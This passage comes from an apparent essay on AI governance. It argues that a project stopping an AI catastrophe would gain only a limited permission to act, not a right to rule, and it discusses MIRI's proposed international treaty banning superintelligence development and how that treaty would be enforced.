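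The lack of worldwide cooperation could also change. Soares called a unified global project unattainable, but added in a footnote that more modest coordination might well succeed. His institute has since put much more effort into such coordination. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, and that it aimed, among other things, to make an international agreement more likely. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, under which major governments would stop anyone from building superintelligence. The 2022 argument applies only if cooperation fails, so this change of emphasis doesn't refute it. But the change does suggest that a group should try to get governments to act before claiming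 that the task has fallen to it.

### Permission to prevent a disaster

Simmons thinks that anyone in an overloaded lifeboat may push away a drowning swimmer who is about to sink it, even without special authority to decide such things. Doing so doesn't make her the captain, and she has no right to tell the other passengers where to row or to keep the drinking water for herself.

The same holds for a project that stops an AI catastrophe. It would be permitted to do what was necessary to remove the danger, and others would be wrong to try to stop it. But it would gain no right to set the terms of world trade, own the asteroids or write a constitution for humanity. Soares accepts much of this, since he wants the group to hand over these decisions.

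The handover could still give the group a good deal of power. A commenter under Soares's post objected that no procedure for developing human values is neutral. Someone has to decide whose values count and how to combine them, and different choices would lead to different futures. The commenter didn't think this was a serious problem, as long as people admitted that they were choosing. It is more serious for a project with no right to rule, because by choosing the procedure the project would use the power it had disclaimed. It should leave that choice to the parliaments, courts and international bodies that existed before the emergency. Many of them are badly flawed, but saving them wouldn't give the project the right to replace them.

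A project that claimed only a permission to prevent disaster would have to accept that others had the same permission. If it were allowed to shut down a dangerous laboratory in Shenzhen, China would be allowed to shut down the project's data centres if they were equally dangerous. Neither could settle the matter by claiming a special right to develop AI. The project would have to show, with evidence that outsiders could check, that the laboratory was a threat and that its own systems were not. If it destroyed a harmless laboratory by mistake, it would owe the owners compensation.

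This limited claim would be harder to keep to if the danger never ended. A single raid on a laboratory is an emergency measure, but inspecting every large data centre in the world for 50 years requires general rules, inspectors, penalties and a way to hear appeals. A body that runs all of this is governing people. Its inspectors would need authority from a treaty or elected legislatures, not only permission to act in an emergency.

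MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to halt work on superintelligence until developers can build it safely. According to MIRI's *Summary*, countries that signed would promise not to develop superintelligence or let anyone in their jurisdiction do so. They would not have to enforce the ban on other countries, but they would have to help with reasonable enforcement measures, or at least not impede them. If sanctions and other methods failed, the agreement would recognise states' right to carry out narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence.

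A country that hadn't signed the treaty would not have agreed to those operations, so they would need some other justification. The danger of superintelligence might provide one if the evidence was strong enough. But the enforcing countries would be under the same ban, so none of them would gain a monopoly on superintelligence by attacking another country's laboratories. A single AGI project that claimed only to be preventing disaster would have to accept similar terms. If governments could make such a ban work, the project could not justify building superintelligence by citing its danger.
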